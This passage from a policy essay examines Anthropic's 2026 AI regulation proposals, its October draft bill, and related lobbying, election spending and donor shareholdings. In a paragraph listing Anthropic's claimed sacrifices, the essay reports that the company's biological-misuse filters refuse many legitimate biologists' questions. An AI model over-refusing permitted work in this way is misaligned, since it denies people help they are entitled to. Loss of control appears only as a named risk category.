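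Anthropic supported all three bills. When it endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that across the country modest bills that mirror industry practice became law and the strictest ones stalled. The Dossier would take this as evidence that Anthropic's practices are becoming everyone's obligations, while Calvin could reply that such laws require almost nothing new of the largest labs. The advantage to Anthropic is also limited, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks too.

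### What Anthropic asked for in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic began asking for much more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. He thought the risks had become clear once Anthropic's Mythos Preview model proved able to find serious flaws in widely used software. He now wanted AI regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

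Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A covered developer would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. It would also have to publish a risk report every six months and engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. A government agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic left lawmakers to decide whether the agency should need a court order.

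The framework also recommended that Congress preempt state law only if the federal regime matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Even then, Congress should override only state rules on the functions the federal regime had taken over, and obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

On 16 October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes how it would work. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each lab, which could pay them directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only if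 the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the core of SB 53 and RAISE.

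Six weeks later Amodei published five principles for legislation. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's report, quotes them at length:

1. Developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government bodies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
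3. Every frontier lab would host embedded evaluators.
4. A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and a regulator could extend the wait.
5. The law would regulate the pace of the whole industry, either by limiting the computing power spent on AI research or by blocking models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards.

The principles also dropped the October draft's approach to state law. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, Amodei wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed.

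The table compares these proposals with SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (a Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Democrat) introduced in July.

| Rule | Which companies | Outside review | Who could halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; a framework only if revenue also exceeds $500 million | None required | Nobody under this law |
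| Anthropic's June framework | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | An independent evaluator | An agency, possibly through a court |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties for richer companies | Yearly audits for large developers, licensed reviewers for the largest | The government, under an emergency power |
| Anthropic's October draft | Based on the June framework | Registered evaluators whom the lab may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
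| Amodei's November principles | Frontier developers | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | The government, after a set procedure |

### Does the threshold catch small companies?

According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks complains that Anthropic wants rules only it can easily meet, and that these would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors. The compute figure seems to support him, since 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of California's threshold and no longer very expensive to reach. Suppose a modern chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that, and the price should keep falling. The European Union's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose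 model above the same figure poses a systemic risk, whatever its developer earns. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an analysis of such thresholds, warns that more efficient designs may make them obsolete.

Under the June framework, however, the start-up with the $14 million model would have no obligations unless it also met one of the financial conditions. Critics who say that 10²⁵ catches small companies leave out these conditions. "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold," Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED. He overstates this slightly, because a start-up that has raised several billion dollars could spend $1 billion a year on research before it sells anything. But it makes sense to cover such a company. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, criticised an earlier federal draft for counting only revenue,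 which would have let a rich lab with no sales train frontier models without obligations.

The October draft probably kept the money conditions, but press accounts of it do not settle the question. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the $500 million and $1 billion figures as terms of the June framework. Anthropic called the bill a translation of that framework into legislative language. Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE in the New York legislature and disliked the draft, also said that it closely matched the framework. The bill's definition of a covered developer would show whether it includes the conditions. If it does not, Sacks would have a much better case.

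Anthropic's framework is more lenient on small companies than the FRONTIER Act is. Under the bill, any developer that passes 10²⁶ FLOP must publish transparency reports and report incidents, even if it has no revenue. A developer must publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits once it has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. The heaviest duties, including continuing review by a licensed organisation, would apply to about five companies. But Anthropic's framework is stricter than the bill for a medium-sized company that earns over $500 million and trains models using between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

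People outside the labs have also argued for regulating by company size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that laws cover large developers rather than particular models. It argued that a powerful system may combine several models with other software, so the computing power used to train any one model is a poor guide to the danger. Neither Dean Ball nor Ketan Ramakrishnan is an obvious ally of Anthropic. Ball went on to work in the Trump White House, and Ramakrishnan later called Anthropic's draft bill "astonishingly bad".

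California legislators first added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to spare start-ups. They later raised it to $500 million as one of several changes "to address opposition concerns", according to a September 2025 analysis for the State Assembly. Anthropic endorsed the bill with its exemptions, so there is little evidence here that it was trying to bring small firms under the rules.

### What compliance would cost

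Nobody can know the cost of rules that have not passed, but an assumed figure shows how the burden would differ between companies. Suppose every covered company had to spend $10 million a year on compliance, while exempt start-ups spent nothing. A covered company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion, so it would spend about 0.015%.

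Relative to its size, the company just above the line thus bears about 130 times Anthropic's burden. If it normally has a 10% profit margin, complying would cost it a fifth of its profit, and it would need another $100 million in sales to make up the loss. A company approaching the line would have a good reason to stay below it for a while, or to arrange its accounts so that it appeared to be below it.

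The burden could be far heavier if the law required embedded evaluators. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is worth $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That is about 0.3% of $65 billion but 40% of $500 million. A small lab would not need a contract of that size, since it has fewer staff and models to watch, but a legislator who wanted to protect competition would have to specify in the law how the requirement scales with company size.

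So the argument about raising rivals' costs has some force for companies big enough to be covered but too small to absorb the expense, a group critics seldom mention. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the June threshold captures only a few developers. Most of the money in the market belongs to OpenAI, Google and the other giants, for whom $10 million is trivial, so paperwork would be a poor way for Anthropic to hurt its main competitors.

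A power to delay models could hurt the labs more. If every lab had to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, the labs would keep their current order. That would help the leader, although a developer below the thresholds could use the time to catch up. Much would depend on how the law defined a "much more capable" model. If it compared each new model with the best in the industry, only the leader would ever have to wait. If it compared the model with the developer's own previous one, labs that were catching up would also have to wait, and the leader would gain.

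In his fifth principle, Amodei offered legislators a choice between capping the computing power used for research and blocking models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. He prefers blocking, because it rewards a lab for improving its safeguards, while a cap only slows the lab down. The argument is sensible, but it is also convenient for a lab that believes its safeguards are the best in the industry. A cap, by contrast, would bind any company with large data centres, including Anthropic.

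### Open models and rules that widen

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. They can't withdraw it after release, and users can often strip out its safeguards. Under the June framework, an evaluator would judge the risk of a covered model as deployed, including its active safeguards, so an open model could fail where an equally capable closed model passed. A small open-weight lab would be exempt, but a company of Meta's size would not, and Meta's open models compete directly with Anthropic's products.

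Whether stricter treatment of an open model is protectionism depends on how dangerous the model is. If strangers can use it to build a biological weapon, the stricter treatment follows from the risk. If they can't, a regulator who assumes the worst about every open model would be shielding closed labs from cheaper competition. An accuser would need to show that evaluators applied different standards to equally dangerous open and closed models, or that Anthropic pushed for that.

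The November essay also called for stronger measures against distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which can let a competitor copy expensive work cheaply. Amodei says that distillation is generally not a major commercial threat to Anthropic and that his concern is national security. These measures would still benefit every company whose models others want to copy.

A start-up might also worry that rules that exempt it today will cover it later. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would review the definition of a covered developer at least once a year. Anthropic also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense, since dangerous models could become cheap to train. Such a threshold could cover a small company with a clever method. Anthropic proposed legal safeguards against excessive agency discretion, but it did not promise to keep the financial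 conditions for coverage. Even if those conditions stayed fixed, more companies would meet them as the industry grew.

In California, an agency can't extend SB 53 to small companies by itself, because legislators removed the attorney general's power to change the law's definition of a developer by regulation. A state department can now only recommend changes to the legislature. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found that the rulemaking powers in Anthropic's October draft were also "almost nonexistent" compared with those in the FRONTIER Act. He criticized this because weak rulemaking powers make it hard to keep up with new dangers, but they would also make it hard for an agency to extend the law to small companies.

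### The charge that labs want weaker rules

More documents support Calvin's fear that the labs want rules too light to constrain them. In 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a white paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that Time magazine published the following year. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. A month earlier Altman had asked the US Senate to introduce licensing. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied Brussels along similar lines, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI contributed to the change. Small companies want light rules as well. Later in 2023 France and Germany pressed for self-regulation of general-purpose models, partly to protect their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

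The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 produced clearer evidence about Anthropic. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, undergo yearly outside audits and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the issue should be left to the federal government. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators limited the state's power to sue over poor precautions before any harm had occurred and dropped a proposed new agency. Legislators accepted much of this, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, publicly acknowledged Anthropic's part in the changes. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

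In this case, Anthropic asked for specific changes and got many of them, and the changes reduced enforcement. Calling this capture would also require showing that the original version served the public better and that Anthropic knew it. Anthropic said the science was too young for officials to dictate precautions in advance, and many people with no stake in the company believed this too.

Industry pressure shaped SB 53 as well. An earlier California State Assembly analysis records that the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended. The later analysis lists the changes the opponents obtained, including the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or an agreement with a federal testing body. Amodei says that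 Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed and "were not the limiting factor". The later analysis fits his account, since it attributes the changes to the opposition and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The official record therefore connects an industry demand to a weaker law in the case of the audits, but nothing comparable connects Anthropic to a provision that harms start-ups.

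These compromises have a reasonable defence. The stricter SB 1047 never became law, while the milder SB 53 did. If the alternative to a weak law was no law, the public may have gained from the compromise. That defence fails when a weak federal law replaces state laws already in force, which is why preemption arouses so much anger.

A law built on company frameworks also lets labs weaken their commitments. SB 53 requires a lab to follow its published framework, but the lab may revise that framework if it explains why. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, to slow or stop unilaterally, from the third version of its policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By then Anthropic had published a separate SB 53 compliance framework, which Calvin describes as weaker than the main policy and lacking binding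 provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defends both documents as necessary for flexibility. But in June 2025 he had argued for legislation because a lab's incentives might change, and the resulting law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise.

### The October draft and preemption

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework. Since those state laws mostly follow what the large labs already do, this would extend the existing standard nationwide without necessarily raising it.

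Anthropic's October draft went further in some respects, but it dismayed people who had campaigned for safety laws. Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin objected most to the combination of two provisions. One seemed intended to stop states from suspending a dangerous model, which would leave that power to the federal government. The other made the federal power very hard to use. Officials would have to show that nothing short of a suspension would prevent an imminent catastrophe, and the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer. He thought the country would be less protected than under existing law.

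Bores pointed out that Anthropic had broken its own rule. In June it had opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its framework, and he considered the draft weaker than both the framework and some state laws. A comparison mostly supports his view. The framework listed automated AI research among its four dangers, but the draft did not include it as a ground for halting a model. The framework had also explored licensing evaluators, while the draft would only register them. Bullock warned that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least troublesome reviews. However, the draft would let a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally, whereas the June remedies had focused on deployment.

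Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. In his reply, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that the draft was an early translation of the June ideas and that Anthropic would revise the preemption clauses to preserve more state authority. He correctly noted that the threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties came from California law, but California uses those figures to define which risks a lab must plan for, while the draft would use them to determine when a judge could intervene. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) adds that the bill would not let the government block a model over other harms, such as fraud.

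Anthropic had an unusual reason to want a judge involved. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A rule that only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and only through a court, would have protected Anthropic from a hostile president. Bullock, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but preferred the FRONTIER Act, accepted that even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit the government's power to suspend models. But the rule would also make it harder for a responsible president to stop a reckless lab.

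By the end of November Anthropic had moved towards its critics on state law and licensing. The critics may have persuaded it, or it may have been adjusting to the likely votes in Congress. Most Democrats in Congress opposed preemption, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the principles appeared after a Democratic wave in the midterm elections, when the party was due to take over Congress in January. Cimino promised to revise the preemption language before the elections, which is some evidence that criticism had an effect apart from the result.

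The new principles did not satisfy critics who think Anthropic wants too much power. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the regulation he proposes would necessarily rely on institutions controlled by Anthropic, its investors or its friends. The principles do not require that, since a government agency could do the testing itself and would license any outside body that took part. The objection is stronger if the government licenses only evaluators from Anthropic's circle.

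### Positions that cost Anthropic money

Calvin challenged Anthropic on more than the draft bill. He listed nine things that seemed to him to conflict with Anthropic's warnings, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the weaker scaling policy. Amodei replied with a list of decisions from the past year that he said had served safety at a commercial cost to Anthropic and far outweighed Calvin's list. thezvi reprints the exchange.

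He gave several examples besides the support for SB 53. Anthropic's filters against biological misuse block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own looser limits. The company had Mythos-class models in February but delayed general release until June, and he thought the delay had lost it much of a lead of several months. It refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, even through third countries. It supports chip export controls despite objections from partners it depends on, and it has publicly argued that the government should have the power to block models, including Anthropic's own.

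Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the episodes on Calvin's list better, including the draft bill. He regarded the chips, computing deals and research spending as ordinary business, and defended them with what he calls a "race to the top", arguing that a lab has to be at the frontier for its safety practices to influence other labs.

These sacrifices count against the theory that Anthropic's warnings are only a sales technique. A company that cared only about revenue would probably not annoy its biologist customers or turn away Chinese ones. The delay of Mythos and the lost sales are stronger evidence than export controls, because they were immediate and helped competitors, while export controls also hold back Chinese labs that compete with Anthropic. Anthropic holds most of the figures that would show how much it sacrificed.

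The race-to-the-top argument also has a weakness, whatever sacrifices Anthropic has made. It gives Anthropic a public-spirited reason to stay ahead, and therefore to prefer rules that let it do so. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a powerful new model to build the next one, while Anthropic plans to try 14 days on its own. That gap, like the September essay, is consistent with both a sincere motive and a self-serving one. However, Anthropic has already postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, though no law required its competitors to wait too.

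## Who pays for AI advocacy

The labs promote and oppose rules by paying lobbyists and funding groups that spend on elections. Critics of Anthropic also point to wealthy donors who own shares in the company and pay for much of the research, campaigning and journalism about AI risk. Lobbyists and election committees must file public reports, so outsiders can track the labs' spending fairly well, but foundations have to reveal much less about what they own.

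### Lobbying in Washington

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, more than any other big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Three other filings show $2.15 million for the chip designer Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, 2026).

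Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending started low and is growing fast. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that in the first half of the year Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, while Google stayed at its usual level of about $6.5 million. Over the first nine months, Anthropic spent $5.64 million and OpenAI $3.75 million. These are small sums for companies of this size. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue over the same nine months at $33.2 billion. Federal lobbying therefore cost it about 0.017% of revenue.

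Published totals need some care. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, put the third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the three filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a definition from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. That difference makes Nvidia hard to compare with the labs, but it can't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the three filings. Presumably POGO counted some spending that the other tallies left out.

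A filing also lists the subjects a company raised, but not what it asked for. Anthropic's list included export controls, the AI provisions of a child safety bill, and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for their own electricity. OpenAI's included safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. The antitrust item is relevant to Sacks's talk of a cartel. Depending on its wording, such protection could let labs warn each other about a dangerous model, or it could let them agree on much more. Only the text OpenAI proposed would show which of these it wanted.

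Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Lobbying totals can't support that claim because they combine spending on efforts to get stricter rules with spending on efforts to get weaker ones, and the spending on the 2026 elections contradicts it.

### The midterm elections

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on a race as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. Two networks of super PACs dominated. Leading the Future got money from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First got money from Anthropic and from Amodei himself. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* explains that preemption is one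 of the main issues dividing such groups. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
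| Largest shared fight (Alex Bores, New York primary) | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

So the side that wanted more regulation probably spent more. Anthropic had announced a gift of $20 million to Public First in February, about a third of what the group says it spent. The people behind Leading the Future have put more money into politics than its total suggests. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the contributions of Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million. Those figures cover all their giving in the election cycle, mainly to help Republicans, so not all of it counts as spending on AI policy.

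Leading the Future's better win rate means little because it backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many with hardly any record on AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a committee gives modest sums to people who will win anyway, to earn their loyalty and improve its win rate. By her count, AI and cryptocurrency groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But $64 million of the groups' money was crypto money spent on a single Ohio race, so her tally is a poor measure of what AI groups achieved.

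Individual races are more informative. Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost his Democratic primary in June even though Public First outspent its rival there by nearly two to one. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's network spent more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First had other failures. For example, it spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who then lost the general election to the Democratic incumbent. The best-known winners it backed were Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law.

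The money explains little of the November result. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes Democrats winning control of Congress amid public anger about data centres, and two-thirds of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Both networks had largely stopped backing candidates directly by the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. An effect would be easier to detect in primaries, where fewer people vote and party loyalty can't decide the result. Leading the Future won the biggest of those, but one primary with several candidates is not enough to show what effect $8 million has.

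Neither side clearly bought anyone's opinion. Wiener and Rutinel had written their laws before Public First spent anything on their campaigns for Congress, and the original SB 1047 was stricter than Anthropic wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. To show capture, an accuser would have to find a vote or a clause that changed after the money arrived, and the new Congress will not have cast any votes until it sits in January.

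The spending may also scare politicians it never targeted. A state legislator who watched Bores lose might hesitate to sponsor a similar bill, and a count of election winners would not show that effect. But the Bores race also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. After OpenAI's staff protested, Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. Still, the group has an easier job than Public First does. Its spokesman pointed out that a regulation bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents can block a law with far fewer senators than its supporters need to pass it.

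Anthropic's donations sometimes conflicted with its lobbying. Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. In October, Anthropic was showing Congress a draft bill that would have overridden the core of Wiener's SB 53. Critics who treat Public First as a branch of Anthropic's lobbying operation have to explain why the company would pay to elect someone likely to oppose its bill.

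Meta has its own committees, which concentrate on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on these elections, more than either national network reported spending. The plan makes sense for a company that dislikes laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, since state legislatures pass them. But the $65 million is a planned figure, and congressional election results don't show how Meta's candidates for state office did.

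### Donors with Anthropic shares

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. The round raised $124 million and valued the company at about $461 million, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, which also cites a CNBC report that Tallinn didn't expect to make money from it. His exact current stake isn't public, but reports that he could gain tens of billions of dollars imply at least 1.3% at a company value of $1.5 trillion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directs much of his giving to groups that work on AI risk. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, a pause that would have applied to Anthropic.

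Dustin Moskovitz invested in the same round. Forbes reported that he and Cari Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Their foundation, Good Ventures, holds the shares, but its latest available tax filing does not show how many. Protos found that the filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and lists hundreds of public stocks by name, but groups private holdings into generic categories and never mentions Anthropic.

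The size of the stake therefore rests on two estimates by Forbes, one of $500 million and a later one of up to 0.8% of the company. The share that $500 million represents depends on when Forbes made the estimate. It would have been about 0.8% of Anthropic in March 2025, when investors valued the company at $61.5 billion, but only about 0.27% by September 2025, when they valued it at $183 billion. Bass dates the estimate to early 2025, while Protos says that Forbes made it by November.

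Anthropic's IPO has raised all of these numbers. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The first trade the next day implied a value of about $2 trillion. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so the table also shows 5% of each value.

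| Assumed stake | At $965 billion (May 2026) | At $1.5 trillion (flotation price) | At $2 trillion (first trade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, Forbes's upper bound | $7.7 billion | $12 billion | $16 billion |
| 5% of that | $386 million | $600 million | $800 million |
| 0.27%, if the $500 million estimate dates from September 2025 | $2.6 billion | $4.1 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 5% of that | $130 million | $205 million | $270 million |

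The last two columns are slightly too high. Anthropic issued about 956 million new shares in the flotation, roughly 5% of the total, so an investor who held 0.8% beforehand and sold nothing would now hold about 0.76%.

The foundation also doesn't have to spend these sums on AI advocacy. It can count grants to any charity towards its 5%, including the global health work it has supported for years, and it can pay them out of its other assets. The Townhall column says Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on "AI safety advocacy" but does not say how much of that went to scientific research. Good Ventures' next filings may be more helpful, because a foundation that lists its public stocks by name should have to list Anthropic now that it is a public company.

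### Bass's self-feeding loop

Bass thinks this wealth has created "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off". In his account, Anthropic's growth enriches the foundation, which funds more warnings about AI and the evaluators who claim to address the danger. The warnings make Anthropic's models look powerful and make regulation that helps the company more likely, so its shares rise and enrich the foundation further.

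Bass is right that Anthropic's growth enriches the foundation, but he goes too far in saying that the stock makes up the majority of Good Ventures' portfolio. If the $10.1 billion in the tax filing included the stake at $500 million, and the other $9.6 billion has kept its value, a 0.8% stake (Forbes's upper bound) would have been 45% of the foundation's assets at the May valuation. At the flotation price it would be 56%, so Bass may now be right, but only if the actual stake is close to that upper bound. A 0.27% stake would be about 30% at the same price.

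The same figures weaken his claim that the safety movement would be crippled if Anthropic failed. If its Anthropic shares became worthless, Good Ventures would still have $9.6 billion and would have to give away about $480 million a year. Moskovitz was also funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed.

The next step in the accusation is that a richer foundation leads to louder warnings, and Bass's main example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar charge in the Washington Examiner three days after Bass's post. Coefficient Giving's records show two awards to Tarbell worth $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. But $3.7 million is only about 1% of the $386 million in the table, so the foundation's new wealth has not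 so far led to heavy funding for journalists. Tarbell says that its donors do not control its reporting. One way to check is to compare whether its journalists treat Anthropic more gently, or its competitors more harshly, than other reporters do. Neither Bass nor his critics have published such a comparison.

The foundation gets its money back only if the warnings raise Anthropic's value, though they would not need to raise it by much. If the foundation spent $386 million on warnings in a year, it would recover the money if they made the company 5% more valuable, or about $48 billion at the May price. Anthropic's value has since risen by far more than that. The foundation would recover the Tarbell grants if the company gained about $460 million, or 0.05%, a change too small for anyone to detect. The arithmetic therefore doesn't refute Bass's theory, which depends on whether public alarm about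 AI raises or lowers Anthropic's value.

Anthropic's revenue growth is an obvious explanation for the rise, and it has nothing to do with alarm. Revenue for the first nine months of the year grew from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in 2026. Bass could answer that warnings advertise the product, and perhaps some customers do conclude that a dangerous model must be a good one. But Anthropic did not rely on this when it was selling its shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, found that the document mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Securities lawyers tend to tone down any document, but a company that profited from fear would have had good reason to resist them. CNBC had also reported that the filing would list a backlash against AI as a risk to the business.

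Anthropic's accounts show that risk. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports commitments to buy more than $450 billion of computing power by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. Forty-three cities voted in November to restrict data centres. If Congress capped the computing power a lab could use, Anthropic might have to pay for capacity it was not allowed to run, so strict regulation could cost Moskovitz's foundation billions. Public alarm is also an unreliable way to get rules that hurt only Anthropic's competitors, since it may lead to Sanders's new agency or a ban on data centres instead.

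The two replies from Moskovitz's side are accurate but narrow. His statement that the shares bring "no personal benefit" answers the charge that he is enriching himself, but a conflict of interest remains because people who run a foundation usually want it to have more to give away. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, objected that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Coefficient is legally separate from Good Ventures, so it is wrong to accuse Coefficient of owning part of a company that its grantees assess. But Coefficient still has more to distribute when the foundation's shares rise.

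### Holden Karnofsky's ties

Karnofsky connects the grantmaker and the lab more closely than the shares do. He stepped back from running Open Philanthropy in 2023 and joined Anthropic in early 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is one of the lab's seven co-founders. Business Today reports that each co-founder would keep shares worth more than $18 billion after the flotation, at a price of $78. So the household's personal stake in Anthropic is larger than the highest estimate of Moskovitz's holding at that price.

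When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it publicly disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's conflict of interest policy requires staff who investigate grants to list their relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides whether an employee must disclose a conflict to the people approving a grant, have the grant independently reviewed, or withdraw from the decision.

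This is a sensible policy, but its public summary doesn't say what the organisation decided in Karnofsky's case or any other. It covers the private interests of staff but has no rule for conflicts arising from shares held by the foundation that funds the grants. To show that Karnofsky's marriage affected a grant, an outsider would need to know who approved it and whether someone without his ties would have rejected it. After he moved to Anthropic, he could have influenced grants only through former colleagues, the kind of social channel that Kwak described and that is hardest to prove.

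The financial ties between Anthropic and the safety movement will probably grow. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If each is worth $18 billion, the pledges total about $100 billion, or ten times the assets Good Ventures reported in its last filing. The co-founders may give most of it to causes such as global health. But if even a tenth goes to groups working on AI, Bass's description of the movement as dependent on Anthropic stock will be much more accurate than it was when he made it.

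### Mistakes in following the money

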